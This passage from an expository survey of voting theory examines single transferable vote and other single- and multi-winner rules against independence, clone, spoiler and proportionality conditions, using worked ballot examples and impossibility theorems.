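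Smith had also shown that no points-and-elimination rule of this kind satisfies positive association, so changing the points would not make STV satisfy it.

Lederer sees no reason to want reinforcement at the bottom, and proves another theorem without it or the clones condition. The theorem keeps anonymity, neutrality, continuity and independence at the bottom, and adds quasi-reinforcement and minority protection. If every ranking returned for one electorate is also returned for another, quasi-reinforcement requires the combined electorate to get exactly the first electorate's rankings. Under minority protection, a candidate with more than 1/m of the first preferences, where m is the number of candidates, cannot come last. Only single-seat STV satisfies all six conditions.

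Kemeny's rule meets every condition in Lederer's theorem except minority protection. On the 100 ballots it puts a last, although a has 44% of the first preferences, well over a third. STV instead puts c last, with 27% of the first preferences. Whether STV's ranking is better depends on whether a, the favourite of a large minority, deserves a higher place than c, who beats both rivals head to head.

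Freeman and colleagues also found that the theorem needs the condition of reinforcement at the bottom. A rule they call nested runoff voting, which chooses each candidate to eliminate by running STV on the reversed ballots, is independent at the bottom and independent of clones, but it is not STV. They left open whether any points-and-elimination rule other than STV is independent of clones when the output is only a winner.

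### Choosing between clones, and near-clones

Independence of clones does not determine which clone should win. Berker and colleagues give an example with 12 voters, of whom 3 vote a₁a₂bc, 2 vote a₂a₁bc, 4 vote bca₂a₁ and 3 vote ca₂a₁b. STV eliminates a₂ first, then c, and a₁ beats b by 8 to 4, even though nine of the 12 voters prefer a₂ to a₁. STV fails a stronger condition, composition consistency, which requires a rule to choose the best group of clones and then the best member of that group. Berker and colleagues show how to make any rule that treats candidates alike satisfy this condition, by applying the rule first to the groups of clones and then within the winning group.

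They suggest this gap may partly explain why major American parties still hold primaries before ranked-choice elections. Another possible reason is that voters and candidates do not believe clones are harmless. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) proves that STV satisfies a version of the condition meant for people with limited reasoning ability, because the count proceeds in simple rounds.

A more serious limit is that the guarantee covers only perfect clones. Suppose 15 voters list only x and 14 list only z, so x wins. A new candidate y enters, and 10 of the 15 x voters now rank y first and x second. Candidate x has only 5 first preferences and is eliminated, and z beats y by 14 to 10. Woodall had hoped for a condition that would require x or y to win in such cases, but knew of no sensible rule that met it.

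Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, measures how close two candidates are to being clones by the share of voters who do not rank them next to each other. His weak condition requires only that we can remove at least one of the pair without changing whether the pair, or any other candidate, wins. With four or more candidates, single-seat STV can fail it however small that share is. An election with 405 voters shows how:

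| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 100 | a b c d |
| 100 | b a c d |
| 100 | d a b c |
| 101 | c d a b |
| 2 | a d b c |
| 2 | b d a c |

Only four voters rank another candidate between a and b. When all four candidates stand, d goes out first with 100 votes, then c with 101, and a wins. If b withdraws, a has 202 votes, d has 102 and c has 101. Candidate c goes out, and d beats a by 203 to 202. If a withdraws instead, d beats b by the same margin, so a or b wins only if both stand.

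Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule, two Condorcet rules that are also independent of perfect clones, fail in the same way. With three candidates, STV satisfies the weak condition when it elects a single winner and at most a third of the voters separate the pair. Elections like the 405-voter one seem rare in practice. Delemazure found that for 94% of the closest pairs on Scottish ballots, removing either candidate did not change the single-seat result.

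### Maskin's condition

Maskin weakened Arrow's condition differently, letting the collective order of x and y depend on each voter's order of x and y and on how many candidates that voter ranks between them. The Borda count meets this condition because the gap between the two candidates' totals depends only on that information. For example, a voter who ranks x above y with two candidates between them gives x three more points than y.

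Single-seat STV fails even this weaker condition. In the 100-voter election, the winner switches from b to c when the 44 voters change acb to cba, even though c stays directly above b on their ballots and no other ballot changes. Two-seat STV also fails it in the 151-voter election, where no voter ever ranks anyone between b and c.

Maskin proved that the condition, together with several other standard ones, implies the Borda count when voters form a continuum. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extended the result to finitely many voters by adding a condition that small changes in preferences should not matter too much. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructed rules for three candidates that satisfy the condition and are quite different from Borda. With four or more candidates, *Good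 election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves that only Borda satisfies the condition along with unrestricted domain, weak Pareto, anonymity and neutrality.

Maskin argues that his condition is still strong enough to rule out spoilers, but this holds only for a fixed list of candidates. *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance* (Goto 2026) gives a case in which adding a losing candidate changes the Borda winner. Two voters prefer x to y and three prefer y to x, so y wins. If x′ enters and every voter ranks it just below x, then x wins with 7 points to y's 6. Under STV, y wins either way.

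### Later preferences

STV's best-known independence property is that adding a later preference to a ballot neither helps nor harms the candidates already on it. Woodall calls the two halves of this property later-no-help and later-no-harm, and STV satisfies both with any number of seats.

Under Woodall's own single-seat alternative, Descending Acquiescing Coalitions, voters can defeat their favourite by adding a second choice. For each set of candidates, the method counts the voters who put no outsider above any member of the set. It then works down from the largest count, eliminating everyone outside each set in turn. If 11 voters choose ab, 7 choose b and 12 choose c, it elects b. If the seven b voters add c as a second choice, c wins. Under STV, c wins in both cases.

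This protection for earlier choices prevents STV from electing c, the Condorcet winner, in the 100-voter election, because a rule that elected c would have to use the preference for c over b on the ballots of a's 44 supporters.

Woodall proved that no Condorcet rule can satisfy either later-no-help or later-no-harm. An example for later-no-help has 15 ballots: 3 abc, 2 acb, 3 bca, 2 bac, 3 cab and 2 cba. A rule that treats the candidates alike must tie all three, but a tiny change in the proportions breaks the tie, say in favour of a. If the abc voters then list only a, c beats b by about 7 to 5 and a by about 8 to 7, so a Condorcet rule must elect c. The later preferences on those ballots therefore helped a. A similar example proves the result for later-no-harm.

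An impossibility theorem that Woodall published in 1987 concerns the cost of keeping both halves. No single-seat rule can combine them with these three conditions:

- If more than half the voters rank some set of candidates above all others, somebody from that set wins.
- A candidate listed on fewer ballots than a rival has first preferences does not win.
- Replacing ballots with ones that list only x never harms x.

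Woodall later showed that the conflict remains without the second of these. STV fails the last one. In the 25-voter election that showed its failure of positive association, a also loses if the two bca voters switch to listing only a, rather than to abc. Plurality satisfies that condition but fails majority rule. No rule that satisfies both later-preference conditions can have every property on Woodall's list that plurality has, plus another from the list, and the same is true for single-seat STV.

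## Can any rule for electing several winners satisfy independence?

Spoilers would be a stronger objection to STV if some other rule for electing several winners had none. Whether such a rule exists depends on what the ballots record. With rankings, every rule that guarantees seats by the Droop quota and can settle near-ties has spoilers. With approval ballots, some proportional rules have none, as long as voters approve the same candidates regardless of who else runs. Arrow's pairwise condition is harder to meet, and using approval ballots does not solve that problem.

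### Ranked ballots

For one seat, Woodall gives a short proof that rests on two assumptions. The first is that when only two candidates stand, the one preferred by more than half the voters wins. The second, which he calls discrimination, is that if a set of ballots produces a tie, some arbitrarily small change in the proportions of the different ballots must produce a definite winner.

As already explained, any rule that picks a winner and follows the majority between two candidates has a spoiler when the majorities form a cycle. If the voters split equally among abc, bca and cab, the rule may declare a tie, but discrimination requires it to pick a definite winner for some set of ballots nearly identical to these, and the majorities on those ballots still form a cycle.

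The proof needs both assumptions. A rule that always ranks the candidates in the same order has no spoilers, but it ignores majorities. A rule that elects the Condorcet winner, and declares a tie among all the candidates when there is none, respects majorities and has no spoilers. Deleting a loser leaves the Condorcet winner unbeaten, and a tie among all the candidates leaves no loser to delete. But small changes to the ballots do not remove a majority cycle, so they cannot break the tie under this rule.

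Brubach and colleagues extend the argument to k seats, where k is at least two. They take k − 1 strong candidates and three weak ones, a, b and c. A large group of 3N voters ranks every strong candidate above every weak one, and a small group of 3M voters ranks every weak candidate above every strong one. Each group divides equally among the orders abc, bca and cab and spreads its support evenly over the strong candidates. The strong candidates win k − 1 seats and one weak candidate, say a, wins the last. If b withdraws, voters in both groups prefer c to a by two to one, so they argue that any reasonable rule would give the seat to c instead.

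For a proportional rule, the first step follows from proportionality for solid coalitions with Hare's quota, once N is at least (k − 1)M. For a majoritarian rule, it is a mild extra assumption. The rule must also choose one of a, b and c, whose positions are identical, so it needs something like Woodall's discrimination property. The last step is the most open to doubt, because when N is much larger than M, the 2M voters who put c first are too few to fill a quota, and proportionality does not guarantee c the seat. A rule that filled leftover seats alphabetically could satisfy proportionality and still elect a.

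Different group sizes close this gap for rules that meet the Droop version of the condition, as STV does. Let each of the k − 1 strong candidates be the first choice of 20 voters. Let 30 other voters split equally among the rankings abc, bca and cab, with the strong candidates below. There are 20k + 10 voters, so the Droop quota is at most 20. Every strong candidate must therefore win, which leaves one seat for a, b or c. If a takes it, deleting b leaves 20 voters with c first, so proportionality requires c to win, and b is a spoiler. By symmetry, there is also a spoiler if b or c takes the seat.

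With one seat, this example is Woodall's cycle, and with two seats it has 50 voters. So for any number of seats, a rule that meets Droop proportionality will have spoilers if it picks a definite committee from these ballots, or from a larger set in almost the same proportions. Replacing STV with another rule of this kind could make spoilers rarer but not eliminate them.

### Where each rule goes wrong

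Bloc voting, k-Borda and Chamberlin–Courant do not meet the Droop condition, so the last argument does not cover them. A single election with two seats shows how each of them can fail, along with the expanding approvals rule, which does meet the condition. Let 26 voters rank four candidates:

- 12 vote wabx.
- 6 vote baxw.
- 3 vote xbaw.
- 5 vote axbw.

| Rule | Winners when all four stand | Winners without x |
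|---|---|---|
| Bloc voting | a and w | a and b |
| k-Borda | a and b | a and w |
| Chamberlin–Courant | a and w | b and w |
| Expanding approvals | a and w | b and w |
| Condorcet committee | a and b | a and b |
| STV | b and w | b and w |

Under bloc voting, a is in the top two on 23 ballots, w on 12 and b on 9. Deleting x moves b from third to second on the five axbw ballots, so b rises to 14 and passes w.

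Under k-Borda, when x is deleted, every other candidate loses one point on each ballot that ranks them above x. Candidate b is above x on 18 ballots and falls from 41 points to 23. Candidate w is above x on only 12 and falls from 36 to 24, so w takes b's seat.

Chamberlin–Courant counts only each voter's best-placed committee member, but that member also loses a point when a candidate ranked below it is deleted. With x in the race, {a, w} beats {b, w} by 66 to 65. The best-placed member of {a, w} is above x on 23 ballots, and the best-placed member of {b, w} is above x on 18, so after x is deleted {b, w} beats {a, w} by 47 to 43.

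Faliszewski, Slinko and colleagues (2018), in *Committee Scoring Rules*, put all three rules in one family, in which each ballot gives a committee points according to its members' positions. The rules share this weakness because the points depend on position, and a withdrawal moves every candidate lower on the ballot up one place.

The expanding approvals rule fails independence here because removing x lets b reach the quota a round earlier. The quota is 26/3, or about 8.7 votes. In the first round, w wins a seat with 12 votes, and b has only 6. In the second round, voters also support their second choices, and a overtakes b by about 14.3 votes to 9. Without x, the three voters who put x first support b from the start, so b has 9 votes in the first round and wins a seat before a's wider support counts.

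The Condorcet committee here is {a, b}, since a and b each beat both w and x head to head. The rule can have spoilers only when no Condorcet committee of the right size exists. In Brubach and colleagues' two-seat example, the strong candidate beats everyone and the three weak candidates form a cycle, so no pair is a Condorcet committee. Whichever weak candidate wins the second seat, deleting one of the other two weak candidates creates a Condorcet committee that excludes that winner.

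This rule also gives up proportionality to resist spoilers. In the 26-voter election it leaves w without a seat, although 12 voters put w first and the Droop quota is 9. Woodall's ballots of 36 ad, 34 bd and 30 cd show that the conflict is general. With two seats, proportionality requires electing a and b, who each have more than a third of the first preferences. But the Condorcet committee is {a, d}, because d beats everyone head to head and a beats b and c.

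STV elects b and w with or without x, who is the first candidate excluded. In other STV elections, deleting one loser can replace the entire committee. Brubach and colleagues call such a loser an extreme spoiler. They prove that on some ballots every loser under STV is an extreme spoiler except the first one excluded, who can never be one. Under many of the other rules, all the losers can be extreme spoilers at once. The ballots in these proofs are highly artificial, and nothing close to them appeared in the Scottish elections.

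### Approval ballots

*Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (Lackner and Skowron, 2022) gives an example in which 100 voters use approval ballots to fill three seats. Sixty-six approve a, b and c; 33 approve only d; and one approves only e.

The Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed a family of rules for approval ballots in 1895. Each voter gives a committee a number of points that depends only on how many of its members the voter approves, and the committee with the most points wins. Multi-winner approval voting gives one point for each approved member. Proportional approval voting (PAV) gives 1 point for the first approved member, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third, and so on. The approval version of Chamberlin–Courant gives one point if the voter approves at least one member.

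| Committee | Approval voting | PAV | Chamberlin–Courant |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | 198 | 121 | 66 |
| {a, b, d} | 165 | 132 | 99 |
| {a, d, e} | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The three rules choose three different committees, but all of them satisfy the removal form if approvals stay fixed. A committee's total depends only on its own members, so deleting a loser doesn't change the total of any remaining committee, and the winning committee still has the most points. This argument doesn't work for k-Borda or Chamberlin–Courant with ranked ballots, because a member's points depend on how many other candidates are lower on the ballot.

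PAV also meets a demanding proportionality condition called EJR+, which Markus Brill and Jannik Peters introduced in 2023. It requires that if a group of at least ℓ Hare quotas (ℓn/k of the n voters) all approve the same losing candidate, at least one of them approves ℓ or more winners. The proof for PAV is short.

Suppose that everyone in the group approves fewer than ℓ winners. Adding c to the committee would then raise each of their scores by at least 1/ℓ, so the total score would rise by at least n/k. The enlarged committee has k + 1 members. If a voter approves t of them, removing any one of those t lowers that voter's score by 1/t, so the possible losses for that voter add up to 1. Over all voters they add up to at most n, so removing some member lowers the total score by at most n/(k + 1). This is less than the gain, so replacing that member with c would raise the committee's score,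 which means the committee cannot have been the PAV winner.

Proportionality and the removal form are therefore compatible on approval ballots, but Droop proportionality makes them incompatible on rankings. Dong and Peters (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of Proportionality Notions in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*, help to explain the difference. They say a standard of proportionality satisfies independence of losers if a committee that meets the standard still meets it after some losers are deleted. Nearly all the standards for approval ballots have this property. Under EJR+, for instance, any group with a complaint after the deletion had the same complaint before it.

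Proportionality for solid coalitions lacks this property. In the 50-voter election above, with w as the strong candidate, the committee {w, a} is proportional while all four candidates stand. After b withdraws, 20 voters put c first and are entitled to a seat for c. They were not entitled to one before, because some of them ranked b above c. Local stability, a condition for ranked ballots under which no quota of voters may prefer the same loser to every winner, does have the property, but no committee in this election satisfies it. Whichever pair wins, either the 20 supporters of w or 20 of the other voters agree on a loser they prefer to both winners.

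Dong and Peters also prove how much proportionality any well-behaved standard must demand. Besides independence of losers, they assume three things:

- If voters each approve the candidates of exactly one party, every party gets at least its share of the seats, rounded down, provided it has enough candidates.
- A proportional committee stays proportional if its members gain approvals.
- It also stays proportional if a voter withdraws approval from everyone outside it.

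Any standard that meets all four conditions implies PJR+, a weaker version of EJR+. If a group of voters makes up ℓ quotas and all its members approve the same losing candidate, PJR+ requires at least ℓ winners who are each approved by at least one member of the group.

Voting rules can have a similar property. In *Characterizations of Sequential Valuation Rules* (Dong and Lederer, 2023), independence of losers means that a winning committee still wins if some voters withdraw their approval from candidates outside it. Thiele's rules meet this condition. So do their sequential versions, which add the candidate who raises the score most at each step, because withdrawing approval from losers cannot increase the score they would add. Phragmén's sequential rule also meets it. Under that rule, voters earn money at a steady rate, and a candidate wins as soon as their supporters can jointly pay a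 fixed price. The rule is also both committee monotonic and strongly proportional, a combination that STV lacks.

Satisfaction approval voting fails independence because it divides each voter's single vote equally among the candidates that voter approves. Suppose nine voters fill two seats. Four approve only w, two approve only a, and three approve b and x. Then w has 4 votes, a has 2, and b and x have 1½ each, so w and a win. If x withdraws, b has 3 votes and takes a's seat.

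Dong and Lederer (2023), in *Refined Characterizations of Approval-Based Committee Scoring Rules*, prove that Thiele's rules are the only ones that satisfy independence of losers and the committee versions of anonymity, neutrality, continuity and reinforcement. An earlier characterization of a wider family of rules used a mild efficiency condition instead of independence of losers.

These guarantees depend on voters not changing their approvals when a candidate withdraws. If voters approve their top two among the candidates standing, multi-winner approval voting with two seats becomes bloc voting, which has a spoiler in the 26-voter election. Faliszewski and colleagues describe a ranked version of PAV that counts each voter's top t candidates as approved, and it has the same problem. With t = 2, {a, w} and {a, b} tie on 29 points in that election, but without x, {a, b} wins by 33 to 32.

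### Arrow's condition with committees as alternatives

Thiele's rules give every committee a total score, so they rank all committees of a given size. We can test that ranking against Arrow's independence condition, which requires the collective order of two committees to depend only on which of the two each voter prefers. A natural assumption is that voters prefer the committee with more members they approve.

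PAV fails this test. Suppose 11 voters fill two seats, with six approving a and b, four approving only c, and one approving only a. The committee {a, c} wins with 11 points, against 10 for each of the other two pairs. If the four supporters of c also approve a, {a, b} wins with 14 points to 13 for {a, c}. Yet the six still prefer {a, b}, the four still prefer {a, c}, and the last voter is still indifferent.

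The result changes because the four voters now have a representative in a, so a second one adds only half a point for each of them. PAV depends on how many members of each committee a voter approves, and a preference between two committees does not include that number. Sharing seats in proportion would be hard without it, because the rule could not take into account whether a group already had a representative.

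Any other approval rule that ranks all the committees has the same problem. With six candidates and two seats, a voter can approve none, one or both members of each of {a, b}, {c, d} and {e, f}, and so can rank these three committees in any order, with or without ties. As with ranked ballots, a rule that meets weak Pareto and independence for committees must then let one voter dictate the order of those three. With one seat, ranking candidates by approvals meets Arrow's independence condition. Voters can only approve or not approve each candidate, so a voter's preference between two candidates determines the difference in the points that voter gives them.

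Suppose voters can instead express finer preferences, giving every candidate a value and ranking committees by the total value of their members. This domain is still restricted, because it excludes voters who think two candidates work well only together, but it is wide enough for Arrow's theorem to hold in full.

A voter who ranks committees by adding up the values they give to the members can put any three committees of the same size in any order. This could fail only if one committee's total were always a fixed combination of the other two, say λ times X's total plus μ times Y's. Since the committees are the same size, λ and μ would have to add up to 1. A candidate in X but not Y would contribute λ times their value to the third committee's total. That total includes each candidate's value either in full or not at all, so λ would have to be 0 or 1, and the third committee would be Y or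 X.

Each set of three committees therefore has a dictator, given weak Pareto and independence. Two such sets that share a pair of committees must have the same dictator, because two voters cannot both control the order of that pair. We can get from any set of three to any other by changing one committee at a time, so a single voter dictates the order of all the committees.

Many rules for ranking committees remain available if we give up independence. Skowron and colleagues present Arrow's independence condition as too strong and replace it with consistency, which requires that if two groups of voters each rank one committee at least as high as another, the combined electorate does too. They prove that the committee scoring rules are the only rules that satisfy consistency, treat voters alike and candidates alike, let a large enough majority get its way, and satisfy committee dominance.

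### Filling each seat separately

Elections rarely ask voters to rank committees, and many fill each post by a separate vote. Separate votes satisfy a form of independence, because voters' views of the candidates for sheriff cannot affect the choice of judge. Benoît and Kornhauser (2009) study this procedure in *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral*. They assume that voters' preferences are separable, meaning that a voter's preference between candidates for one post does not depend on who fills the others.

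In one example, three voters choose a sheriff, a judge and a fire chief, with candidates A and B for each post. Voter 1 prefers B only for sheriff, voter 2 only for judge, and voter 3 only for fire chief. Majority voting elects A to all three posts. But if each voter cares more about the post for which they prefer B than about the other two together, all three would rather have B in every post.

Benoît and Kornhauser prove in *Only a dictatorship is efficient* (2010) that, whatever rule decides each post, only a dictatorship can always avoid such results. The theorem requires at least two candidates for each post, and either three or more posts, or two posts with at least three candidates for one of them. With two posts, two candidates for each and an odd number of voters, majority rule also always avoids such results, because the majorities for the two winners must overlap, which gives some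 voter their favourite outcome.

The proof starts with a version of the pivotal-voter argument. Everyone first prefers A to B for every post, and the voters switch to B one at a time. Suppose that at some point the rule elects B to the first post but still elects A to the second. The voters who have switched prefer B for both posts, and the rest prefer A for both. If the switchers care more about the second post and the others care more about the first, everyone would prefer A in the first post and B in the second. Efficiency therefore requires the same voter to be pivotal for every post.

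STV fills its seats together, so this theorem does not cover it. It can still elect a committee when every voter would prefer a different one, as an earlier example showed. In Benoît and Kornhauser's example, three equal groups of voters fill three seats from six candidates. Their rankings are ABDEFC, BCFDEA and CAEFDB. A, B and C each have a third of the first preferences, which is more than a quota, so STV elects them. Every voter gets their first, second and last choices. If all the voters strongly dislike their last choice and see little difference among the others, they would all prefer D, E and F. The Borda count and every Condorcet-consistent method also choose A, B and C.

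Benoît and Kornhauser found no general theorem for elections of this kind. One obstacle is that a rule can use rankings of candidates but in effect hold a vote on whole committees. For example, it could count each voter's top k candidates as a vote for that committee and elect the committee with the most votes. The winning committee is then some voter's favourite, so no other committee can be better for everyone. The rule also has no dictator. Benoît and Kornhauser concede that in a large and varied electorate almost every committee will be somebody's favourite, so a result that every voter would want to change is unlikely in practice. But they worry that a procedure that cannot rule out even such a result gives little assurance that the elected committee is a good one.
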